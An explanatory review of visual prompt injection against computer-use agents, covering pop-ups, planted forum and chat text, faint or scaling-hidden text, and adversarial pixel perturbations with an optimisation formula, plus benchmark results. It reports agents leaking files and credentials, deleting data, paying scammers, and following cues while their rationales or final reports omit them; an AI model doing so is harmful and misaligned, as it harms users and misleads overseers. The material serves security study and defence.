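# How screenshots steer computer-use agents, and whether the agents' stated reasoning shows it

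## What does a computer-use agent see, and when is it being steered?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading a computer's screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The term here covers both agents that operate a whole desktop and those that operate only a web browser. The user states the task in ordinary language, and a program sends it, with a screenshot, to a large AI model that accepts both text and images. The technology is new. In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that earlier models from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI could not give the coordinates of a point in a screenshot, so they could not reliably direct a mouse click. Anthropic had just released a model that could. Both companies now publish tools and instructions for developers building such agents.

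A computer-use agent acts on what the screen displays, so anyone who controls part of the screen has some influence over the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle for under $40. The shop's page lists several kettles, one with a "best seller" badge. A pop-up covers part of the page, and an advertisement image runs down the side. The agent buys a kettle. Did the pop-up, the badge or the advertisement change which one it bought, or what else it did on the way? Could the user find out afterwards?

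### One step of the loop

Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, describes the loop in which a computer-use agent works. The developer's program sends the user's request to the model, which replies with requests for actions, such as a click or a screenshot. The program performs these actions on a real or virtual machine and sends back the results. This repeats without user input until the model sends a reply that requests no action, which serves as the final report. In the guide's example, the user wants a picture of a cat saved to the desktop. Partway through, the model returns one sentence about opening the web browser, along with requests for a click at pixel (512, 742) and a new screenshot.

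Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write a single step as a function, which they call a policy:

$$a_t = \pi(p, h_t, x_t)$$

Here *p* is the prompt (the user's task plus the developer's standing instructions), *h*ₜ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, *x*ₜ is the current screenshot, and *a*ₜ is the next action. The action changes the screen, which produces *x*ₜ₊₁, and the function runs again. An attacker who controls a web page normally cannot change *p*, but can influence the agent through *x*ₜ, and through *h*ₜ at every later step, because the history keeps the old screenshots.

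The formula leaves out the agent's rationale, its written reasoning for the step. With the rationale *r*ₜ added, the function returns a pair, (*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The rationale in the cat example is one sentence, but it can be much longer. One family of agents in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) is instructed to assess its progress, list possible next actions and forecast their consequences before writing the line of code that clicks. The rationale need not mention everything in the screenshot that influenced the click. For example, the agent could discuss price and capacity sensibly and leave out the badge.

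Agents also do not always look at the screen between actions. Anthropic's Claude can return several actions at once, and OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs, with loops and conditions, to operate the interface. Misreading one screenshot can therefore lead to a series of clicks. Anthropic tells developers who want a human to approve consequential actions to put the check before each action, because the model may complete a multistep action in a single turn.

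### Pictures and element lists

A screenshot-only agent receives only an image of the page. To click "Add to cart", it has to find the button in the image and give its coordinates. A structure-reading agent also receives a list of elements taken from the page's underlying code. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, each entry in the list has a type, a label and a reference number, and the model can click an element by its number without locating it on the screen. With this tool, Claude uses references where the page has a usable list and coordinates for content the list does not describe. That content often includes frames embedded from another site, which commonly hold advertisements. A tool from Playwright, a browser-automation project, gives the agent no pixels, only the accessibility tree (the description of a page that browsers prepare for screen readers).

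Papers define "computer-use agent" differently. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for agents that work from screenshots alone, and calls agents that read the page's structure "browser-use agents". *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two names but distinguishes them by whether the agent can access the rest of the computer.

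An agent that reads only a page's code misses altered pixels in a product photograph, while one that sees only screenshots misses text that is in the code but not displayed. Both types may miss some facts, such as the address a button leads to. A screenshot does not show it, and the element lists that Zhang and colleagues describe seem to omit it too, since they gave each element's index, role and label. The type of agent may matter little for ordinary written text. *It's a TRAP!* (2025) compared three forms of page observation, singly and combined, on copies of six well-known sites and found very small differences in how often attacks succeeded, but it left out attacks carried by images, where one would expect a difference.

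### Whose words are these?

The user's sentence about the kettle and the shop's sentences about its offers end up in the same input. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to treat this as a route of attack. Earlier work on "prompt injection" had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues considered an outsider who plants instructions in material that the model will later retrieve, and called this indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar could read the page the user had open. Instructions written on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them. In visual prompt injection, the on-screen form, someone other than the user places an instruction in the visible page so that the agent will obey it.

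Telling a model which words are the user's may never fully stop it from following instructions in other text, David C concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The article compares this problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and data differently, so they can fix in advance which part is data. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

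Developers label the parts of a model's input with tags, one for the user's text and another for tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish text by these tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When text that sounded like a user was placed under the tool-output tag, the classifiers still gave it a 79 to 88 percent probability of being user text in three of the models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

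Those models were reading text, so the experiment does not settle how models treat a command in an image. There is little reason to expect them to do better with images, though, because a screenshot arrives as one image under one label, with words from the shop, a reviewer and an advertiser all inside it. OpenAI instructs developers that text on a page cannot grant permission or override the user, but this is a rule, not a description of how models behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

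### Steering as a difference between two pages

An agent must follow some of the page's instructions to be useful. When a shop's page says "Choose a colour", for example, the agent should choose one. Steering therefore means only a change in the agent's action caused by a cue that the user's task gives no reason to follow. A cue is any feature of the screen that changes the action.

The causal half of the definition calls for a comparison. Take the same task and the same page, once with the cue (*x′*) and once without it (*x*), and let *A* be the set of actions the cue favours:

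$$\text{steering effect} = P(a \in A \mid p, h, x') - P(a \in A \mid p, h, x)$$

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses the same subtraction, called the "flip rate", for language models that answer questions with and without a hint. It compares probabilities because a model may answer the same input differently on different runs. Suppose an agent buys a kettle in 30 of 100 runs without the badge and in 50 of 100 with it. The effect is 20 percentage points, but most of those 50 purchases would probably have happened anyway, and the subtraction doesn't show which ones the badge caused. A rationale that omits the badge may therefore be honest in one run and misleading in another.

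*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) randomly assigned shopping agents to a neutral page, a page with one product preselected, or a page that presented one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. It shuffled the products' positions and pushed half of the agents in each condition towards one set of products and half towards the other, so that a product's own appeal could not be mistaken for an effect of the label. *What Would Falsify It?* also moves its hint from one wrong answer to another. As the paper acknowledges, this changes both which option the hint names and whether the hint agrees with the answer under discussion. Moving a badge from one kettle to its neighbour likewise takes support away from one product and gives it to a rival.

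It is sometimes hard to judge whether the task gives the agent a reason to follow a cue. *No More, No Less* (2026) studied agents that type commands in a terminal, and placed useful hints and irrelevant instructions, or distractors, in the same spot. One model resisted 88 percent of distractors unrelated to its task, 68 percent of those that matched the surrounding workspace, and 50 percent of those closely related to the task. Agents acted on a distractor 9 to 19 percentage points more often when a useful hint appeared beside it. The kettle badge is a milder example of the difficulty. A request for "a good kettle" gives the agent some reason to consider what other people buy. A request that mentions only the price doesn't, but few people would object if the agent used the badge to choose between two kettles at $35.

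### Who made the cue, and why

Planted instructions come from an attacker who wants the agent to obey them. Du and colleagues describe two such attackers, a seller who can upload pictures to somebody else's site and an owner who controls the whole page. Cao and colleagues add anyone who can send the user an email or chat message. An attacker can also use an adversarial image, which need not contain any words. The attacker computes small changes to the pixels that push a model towards a chosen output while the picture looks ordinary to people. The advertisement on the kettle page could be an adversarial image.

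Site owners build deceptive designs, or dark patterns, to lead human customers into choices against their interest, and agents run into them because they use the same pages. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gave agents warnings that mentioned hidden costs, forced continuity (a subscription that keeps charging after a trial) and misdirection. Incidental cues, the remaining kind, are features that nobody meant to override the user's wishes, such as the badge, a product's place in the list and the quality of its photograph.

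The same screenshot can fall into different categories depending on intent. A "best seller" badge is a deceptive design if the shop gives it to whatever it most wants to clear from the warehouse, but an honest badge would look identical. The definition of steering therefore does not mention intent. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame and for choosing a defence, since an attacker, unlike a photograph, will adapt to the defence.

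### Covert to whom?

People often describe these attacks as hidden. Hidden from whom makes a great difference, and there are at least four candidates.

The most obvious safeguard is a person watching the screen. Cao and colleagues say the planted messages they tested are typically easy for humans to detect, but they assume the user has handed over the task and is not watching, so the messages' visibility hardly matters. Another safeguard is software that inspects each screenshot, such as the classifiers Anthropic runs to flag possible injections. Zhang and colleagues built pop-ups that look like routine sign-in or verification notices, with the harmful address only in the page's code. The software can read every word of such a pop-up in the screenshot without seeing that address.

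Developers or monitoring programs, rather than users, usually read the rationale. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the leading companies typically do not show users the raw reasoning, and that logs of an agent's actions are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. That leaves the user with the final report. In their public competition, which had 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, part of the attacker's goal was to conceal the attack in that report. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and a planted message tells the agent to mark a contract deadline as read. The agent does so and returns a normal-looking summary that omits the deadline.

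A cue can be obvious to one of these audiences and hidden from another. Suppose the kettle page's pop-up asks for a sign-in. The agent types the user's password, writes in its rationale that it must sign in to continue, and reports at the end that it has bought a kettle for $34. A person watching would have seen the pop-up, a scanner could have read it, and the rationale mentions the sign-in, but the final report omits it. An altered advertisement image, by contrast, might go unnoticed by the person but be flagged by a scanner that measures pixels.

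### Attack success rate

Most studies of planted cues report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. But the definitions of "goal" and "attempt" vary between studies.

Zhang and colleagues separate three stages: the agent lands on the attacker's page, interacts with it, or completes the harmful act. Some earlier studies counted a click on the pop-up as a successful attack. By that rule, the attack on the kettle page succeeds even if the agent clicks the pop-up and then backs out, but it fails if success requires completing the harmful act. Cao and colleagues report the rate of attempts alongside the success rate, which helps because users shouldn't consider an agent safer just because it tried to upload a bank file and failed.

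Attempts are worse. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by everything their participants tried, failed drafts included, and get rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues let an attacker who knows the defence refine each page for up to ten rounds, and get about 92 percent. These figures do not contradict each other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through the arithmetic. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability

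$$1 - (1 - q)^K$$

When *q* is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent in ten attempts and 98 percent in 392. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two ways to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. It reported success rates of 89 percent for one method and 31 percent for the other, but the first was scored on the best of 392 responses per request and the second on a single response.

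Errors in judging whether an attack worked also distort the results. The judge is often another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. If the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, the measured failure rates are 60 and 46 percent.

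The results also depend on the test conditions. Participants in the competition saw the whole preceding conversation and knew the exact action they had to provoke. Most real attackers would know less, and Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Only 8 of their 41 scenarios involved an agent working from screenshots. Comparisons within one study, with the same pages, goal, number of tries and judge, are more reliable than comparisons across studies.

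An attack success rate is also measured without a control page. This is harmless for a planted instruction to upload a bank file, because an agent shopping for a kettle would almost never do that unprompted, so the rate is close to the steering effect. For a badge, the rate can seriously overstate the effect, because the share of runs in which the agent buys the badged kettle includes those in which it would have bought that kettle anyway.

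## How do messages and pop-ups on a page redirect an agent?

Suppose the pop-up on the kettle page asks the visitor to verify an account before buying a kettle. The user never mentioned an account. Most online shoppers would look for the cross in the corner to close it, but an agent may well click through.

Developers train the underlying models to follow instructions, and the pop-up's instruction appears in the same screenshot as the shop's own text. The agent has to follow some of the page's prompts, such as those to accept cookies or choose a delivery date, so a planted message that resembles one more step does not stand out. Clicking the pop-up is also often easier than working out the next move from a crowded page.

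### Pop-ups and the models of 2024

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added pop-ups to easy tasks from two standard test environments: 50 from OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, and 72 from VisualWebArena, which contains working copies of websites. By default, each pop-up had a headline that restated the user's task, an instruction to click, and an imitation button. On average, clicks on the pop-up made up 92.7 percent of the agents' actions in OSWorld and 73.1 percent in VisualWebArena, and no model fell below 60 percent in any setting. The desktop agents completed between 6 and 58 percent of the tasks without pop-ups, but at most 10 percent with them.

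These results come from five models from 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They count clicks and don't measure harm, because clicking a pop-up did nothing. A pop-up appeared at every step where the screen had room for one, so a single task could add a dozen clicks to the total. The per-step rate can also understate how many tasks were affected. When agents clicked on fewer than a fifth of the pop-ups, the share of tasks with at least one click was usually several times higher than the per-step rate, because a long task offers many chances to click.

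Agents clicked on blank pop-ups at most 4 percent of the time, so they were responding to the text rather than the box. An attacker normally doesn't know what the user asked for, so the researchers also tried headlines based on a language model's guess from the contents of the screen. With these headlines, the click rate for screenshot-only desktop agents fell from 93 to 54 percent. For structure-reading agents, it fell from 92 to 34 percent on the desktop and from 62 to 8 percent on the web. The 92.7 percent therefore applies to an attacker who knows more about the user's request than most would. The request is easy to guess, though, on a page that sells only one kind of product, such as kettles.

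Desktop agents that saw only screenshots clicked a fake virus warning 90 percent of the time, even though it had nothing to do with the user's task. Web agents that also read the page's structure clicked it 1 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that safety training on text helped the web agents, which received the warning as text as well as in the screenshot.

The attack failed mainly when a better move was available. If the user wanted a fact and the page displayed it, agents tended to return the answer. If the task named a familiar tool, such as a command-line terminal, and the terminal was open, they typed the command. This fits the idea that agents take the easiest visible step. It also suggests that an agent shopping for a kettle is safer when the price and the "Add to cart" button are visible than when the pop-up covers them, though the study did not test this directly.

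The pop-ups were visible in the screenshots, but the structure-reading agents also received the attacker's text as a written description of the pop-up image. Leaving that description blank cut their click rate from 92 to 68 percent on the desktop and from 62 to 43 percent on the web, so these agents were responding to both the screenshot and the description.

Zhang, Yu and Yang then read 50 rationales from each type of agent, all from successful attacks on the desktop. The rationales mentioned the spot the pop-up told the agent to click in 88 percent of cases for screenshot-only agents and 90 percent for structure-reading ones. This is only weak acknowledgement, because an agent can name a set of coordinates as its next target without noting that a pop-up supplied them. In a few cases the rationale mentioned nothing from the pop-up. One agent wrote a sensible plan to fill in the departure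 city on an airline's site, but the pop-up still affected where it clicked. Any monitor that reads only the rationale would miss this silent following.

### From a click to a leaked file

Cao and colleagues' VPI-Bench measures whether agents attempt and complete the task an attacker plants on a page. It has 306 test cases on imitations of five platforms: 79 each for Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, 46 for email and 23 for Messenger. The planted message appears as a pop-up advertisement on the first three and as an email or chat message on the other two. The attacker's task might be to upload a file of bank details, delete something, or send a message in the user's name. Just over half the cases combine a leak of private data with an unauthorised action. Three language models judge attempts and completions by majority vote, which agreed with human labels 98 percent of the time on attempts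 and 95 percent on completions.

The first two agents in the table below ran in Anthropic's computer-use framework, with access to files and the command line. The other six ran in Browser Use, an open-source framework for web agents. Each cell gives the percentage of cases attempted, then the percentage completed, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
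| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (whole computer) | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (whole computer) | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| GPT-5 (browser) | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4o (browser) | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (browser) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
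| Gemini 2.5 Pro (browser) | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (browser) | 100 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 (browser) | 100 / 79.0 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

The browser agents and the agents with access to the whole computer ran different cases, so we can't tell from the table which framework is safer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was in both groups. On Messenger it attempted more of the planted tasks with access to the whole computer (59 percent) than in the browser (23 percent), the reverse of the pattern on the shopping and news pages. The form of the input may also have affected the results, because Cao and colleagues put the planted text both on the screen and in the page's HTML, and the browser agents could read it in either place.

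The gap between attempting and completing was mostly modest, except for GPT-4o on the BBC page, with 95 percent attempted and 49 percent completed. A failed attempt can still do harm, since some agents did only half the task, uploading a file but not deleting it.

The user's request made a larger difference. The two whole-computer agents' low rates on the BBC page came from a task that only involved summarising the news. Cao and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on email. The agent attempted 97 percent of the planted tasks when the user asked it to reply to messages, but 17 percent when the user asked for summaries. Replying already involves sending something, so an instruction to send something else looks like part of the task. By the same reasoning, a planted request for card details on the kettle page should work better than one to delete the user's photographs.

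Sonnet 3.5 explicitly identified the planted message as an attack in about two-thirds of the Booking and BBC cases, while the newer Sonnet 3.7 did so in only 17 percent of the Booking cases. On email, both did so less than 16 percent of the time. Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to messages that appeared late in the task, while Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable to those that appeared early.

### Attackers who can only post text

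Only an attacker with some control over a page can add a pop-up to it. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) argue in *WASP* that an attacker who controls a checkout page doesn't need to hijack an agent to collect card numbers, because the page's own form will collect them. Their benchmark gives the attacker only the abilities of an ordinary site member. On copies of the discussion site Reddit and the software-development site GitLab, the attacker can write posts, comments and reports of problems, but can't change the layout or anyone else's text. The planted text therefore appears both on the visible page and in its code.

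Agents began to follow the planted instruction in 16 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the model and setup, but reached the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17 percent. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, had the highest rate on both measures. Many of the attacker's goals required several steps, such as creating an access key and then sending it to an outside address, and the agents of early 2025 often failed partway through. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence".

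Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, connected a desktop computer to copies of websites, so that text on a web page could lead to damage on the user's own machine. The user asks the agent to look something up on a forum, in a chat or in a shared document, and then act on it locally, for example by installing a program. The attacker's text is mixed in with the legitimate instructions. Nine user tasks, 24 attacker goals and four variations in wording make 864 cases. The agents worked from screenshots, so they saw the planted text as part of an image. Each case began with the agent on the page containing that text, and an attack counted as successful if any of three runs reached the attacker's goal.

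GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 92.5 percent of cases and completed it in 66.2 percent. The version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet built for computer use attempted it in 64 percent and completed it in 43 percent. OpenAI's Operator, with a simulated user who approved every request, attempted it in 48 percent and completed it in 31 percent.

The attack's goal explains much of the gap. Deleting a system file takes one command, and on the forum GPT-4o attempted such attacks, which damage or alter data, in 95 percent of cases and completed them in 90 percent. To steal a file, the agent must open it, copy its contents, return to the website and post them. GPT-4o attempted this in 88 percent of cases on the forum, but neither it nor any other agent succeeded there. In the chat program, where sending text takes a single step, GPT-4o succeeded in 30 percent of cases. Chat was the most dangerous of the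 three platforms overall, which Liao and colleagues attribute partly to agents trusting a direct message more than a stranger's forum post.

### Does the gap close as agents improve?

If agents' clumsiness protected users in 2025, more capable agents should be more dangerous. Liao and colleagues tested this on 50 cases that had worked especially well against earlier agents. This time, each agent had to reach the planted text on its own, and the researchers then inspected the runs by hand.

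| Agent | Never reached the text | Tried and failed | Recognised the attack | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 30 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent ignored the text or stopped abruptly. The prediction holds through Opus 4.5, with navigation failures nearly vanishing and the attack's success rate rising to 83 percent. The rate falls to 50 percent with Opus 4.6, released in 2026. In half the runs, the agent identified the planted text as an attack in its reasoning and continued with the user's request. In the other half, it completed the attacker's task. Unlike earlier agents, it never got lost or failed at the attacker's task after attempting it, so the outcome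 depended on whether it recognised the attack.

Other 2026 results look far more reassuring. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) ran handwritten attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on simulated websites such as a staff portal and a bank. The agents received both screenshots and element lists. Some of the planted text was visible, and some was only in the code. None of 140 multistep attacks succeeded, which puts the true success rate for such attacks below about 2.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. In 50 further runs based on VPI-Bench, agents attempted the planted task in 1 of 30 pop-up cases and in 5 of 20 cases where the text was part of the page's content. Saban also cites Anthropic's own browser tests, in which the attack success rate fell from 49 percent for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.3 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Crude pop-ups, at least in their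 2024 form, seem to have largely stopped working on leading models.

Saban attributes the high rates in earlier papers mainly to wording that attackers had optimised by machine. That can't be the whole explanation, because the text in RedTeamCUA follows a simple handwritten template and still redirected Opus 4.6 half the time. The user's task is a more likely reason for the difference. An agent filling in a leave request doesn't need instructions from the page and can ignore any it finds there, but an agent sent to a forum to find out how to install a program has to follow instructions from the page, which include the attacker's.

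*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) tests the same agents on tasks adapted from both WASP and RedTeamCUA. Against an unprotected agent running GPT-5.6-Luna, 7.1 percent of the WASP attacks and 38.5 percent of the RedTeamCUA attacks succeeded. With Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, the figures were 4.8 and 46.2 percent, counting an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs. In the WASP tasks, the agent can usually do its job without reading the planted text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a task that asks the agent to comment that somebody is working on a problem, which it can do without opening the description that contains the attack. A low attack success rate on WASP may therefore mean only that the agent never read the planted text. *ceLLMate* (2025) adds that WASP's attacks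 are fixed, so they become a weaker test as developers train models against them.

The unprotected agents in Seip and colleagues' study also completed 95 to 98 percent of the legitimate tasks in the RedTeamCUA set, so a lack of skill no longer keeps them from carrying out an attacker's instructions.

Some newer attacks leave the agent on its task but plant text that gives a wrong value for something the user asked for, such as a colleague's email address or the location of a program. Seip and colleagues wrote 78 such cases, and the same two unprotected agents accepted the wrong value in 38.5 and 43.6 percent of them. On the kettle page, this would be a review that links to a lookalike shop with the same kettle at $29. The agent would still be buying a kettle for under $40, and its rationale could accurately explain why it clicked. Seip and colleagues also ran ten hard cases from several of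 their test sets on Anthropic's computer-use service with its default settings. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Claude Sonnet 5 failed two, both times by sending a sales report to an impersonator whose address resembled a colleague's.

Ten cases are too few to rank the two models, and all of these rates depend on how hard the attacker tries. In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, 3.1 percent of computer-use attempts succeeded overall, with 16.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 83 percent in the table above. The competition counted every failed draft, while Liao and colleagues had selected cases that already worked on other agents. Saban's automated attacker never succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but it had only five tries per case. The attackers in the adaptive benchmark of Zhang, Zhong and colleagues had more tries and did far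 better. Text alone may also not be the most effective form of attack. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), it never worked on a chat assistant running GPT-5.5, but text combined with images worked 90 percent of the time.

### Products on sale and pages in the wild

Researchers have also attacked products that people can install. The security company LayerX built a web page containing a puzzle that rewards wrong answers, and asked five AI browsers (OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark, and Sigma) and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome to play it. The last move sent the agent to the user's work account on the code-hosting site GitHub, with instructions to copy what it found there. All six copied login credentials from a test file and handed them over. LayerX's explanation is that an agent stops applying its ordinary rules once it has accepted a game's rules.

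This is a visible attack because the puzzle was in plain view, although the page concealed where its last link led. The test does not show whether each product read the screen or the code. LayerX gives no number of runs or success rate, so the test is only a demonstration. The user had asked the agent to play the game, which gave it a reason to follow the page's instructions until they involved the user's credentials. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the test in June 2026, but LayerX had notified the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch failed, and the other three companies did not reply.

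Criminals are trying this too. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns on live websites. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and directed agents to pay $3 for a licence key. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed AI systems to treat the copy as the official site. In both campaigns, the attackers placed the instructions to agents outside the visible area of the page and put supporting claims in metadata meant for search engines. An agent that relied only on screenshots would have missed both the instructions and the metadata. The payment scam did display its payment options to human visitors, so a screenshot could have shown that part of the scam.

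Zscaler, also a security company, tested the two sites on its own agent, using 26 different models. Four made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler had set no spending limit for the agent because it wanted to measure the worst case. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each mistook the DeBank copy for the real site under one set of conditions, but no model did so when it also had the real site for comparison. Zscaler does not report any agent paying outside its tests. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger sums than the licence fee, and Zscaler suspects these came from earlier frauds.

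Many reported attacks on browser agents involve no planted text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let another installed extension forge the user's click and start one of the assistant's built-in tasks, such as reading the user's email, and the screenshot would have shown no sign of this. Seip and colleagues cite a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 planted instructions, or roughly 13 per million addresses. An agent browsing at random would seldom meet one, but the scammers in Zscaler's report had worked to get their pages high in search results, where an agent looking for that library would find them.

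## How can an image that looks harmless to people redirect an agent?

An image such as the advertisement on the kettle page can redirect an agent even when someone is watching, unlike pop-ups and forum posts, which are plainly visible and work because nobody is watching.

Some of these images contain written instructions that people don't notice but software can find and read, however faint they are. Other images are adversarial and contain no instructions for software to read.

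### Text that people miss

Perplexity's browser, Comet, lets a user take a screenshot of a page and ask the built-in assistant about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack that hides instructions in letters almost the same colour as their background. Comet passed the hidden words to the model together with the user's question, without distinguishing the two, and the model then used the browser's tools to follow the instructions. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that a separate text-recognition program read the words, but they couldn't check because Comet's code isn't public. They demonstrate the attack but don't measure how often it works. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

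That attack required the user to take the screenshot, but a computer-use agent takes its own, so it would capture faint text on any page it visited.

Shrinking an image can also reveal hidden text. Many systems shrink large images before sending them to the model, calculating each new pixel from several old ones. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images that look ordinary at full size and show an instruction only after being shrunk. The attack worked on Google's Gemini (through its website, API and command-line tool), Google Assistant, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark. In the command-line demonstration, a user uploaded a picture and the model emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The model could do this because the tool connecting it to the calendar approved every action by default.

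Programs shrink images by different methods, and Trail of Bits had to work out which one each product used before it could attack it. An attacker targeting a computer-use agent would have more to work out, because the browser first resizes the picture to fit the page, and the agent's program may then shrink the whole screenshot. The calendar demonstration used an uploaded file, which skips the browser's resizing, so it doesn't show that hidden text would survive both steps.

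Trail of Bits recommends showing users the exact image that the model receives. That should help someone who uploads a file, but not someone who has left an agent to work unattended. Scanning software could still read the hidden instruction if it inspected the shrunken image rather than the original.

### Pixels that push the model

A model converts a screenshot into numbers and calculates how probable each possible output is. Changing one pixel slightly barely affects these probabilities, but thousands of slight changes that each make the same output more probable can together change what the model produces. A person still sees the same picture, or at worst a slightly grainy one. Researchers have known this about image classifiers since at least 2014.

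To choose the changes, the attacker has to know how the model's output depends on each pixel. An attacker with white-box access can calculate this directly from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Black-box access only lets the attacker send inputs and read the outputs. An attacker without the target's weights can compute the image on a different model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the target.

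Most of these attacks solve some version of the same problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p,\,h,\,x}\Big[\log P\big(y \mid p,\, h,\, T(x \oplus_R \delta)\big)\Big] \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i \text{ in } R$$

The prompt *p*, history *h* and screenshot *x* are the same as in the formula for a single step. *R* is the region the attacker controls, such as the advertisement, and *δ* is the set of changes to the pixels in that region. The symbol ⊕ with the subscript *R* means adding the changes only inside that region. *T* is everything that happens to the pixels on their way to the model. The attacker wants the output *y*, such as a click on a certain button, and *P* is the probability that the model produces it. Taking the logarithm turns a product of many token probabilities into a sum, which is easier to work with. The limit *ε* is the most that any colour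 value may change, which keeps the changes hard to see.

The 𝔼 is an average over many prompts, histories and screenshots. The attacker can't know what the user will ask for or what else the page will display, so the same changes have to work whether the user wants a kettle or a toaster, and whatever products surround the advertisement.

### What happens between the page and the model

Computers adjust colours to suit the monitor, so a model receives slightly different screenshots of the same web page on different machines. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *EnvInjection*, found that this alone could defeat an attack. When they computed changes on a screenshot and then put them into the page, the attack failed every time on all five models they tried. When they accounted for the colour adjustment when computing the changes, it succeeded 96 to 98 percent of the time.

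Agents also resize screenshots to fit the model's input, and some first draw numbered boxes around the clickable elements. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) accounted for the resizing in their calculation and kept their images clear of the boxes.

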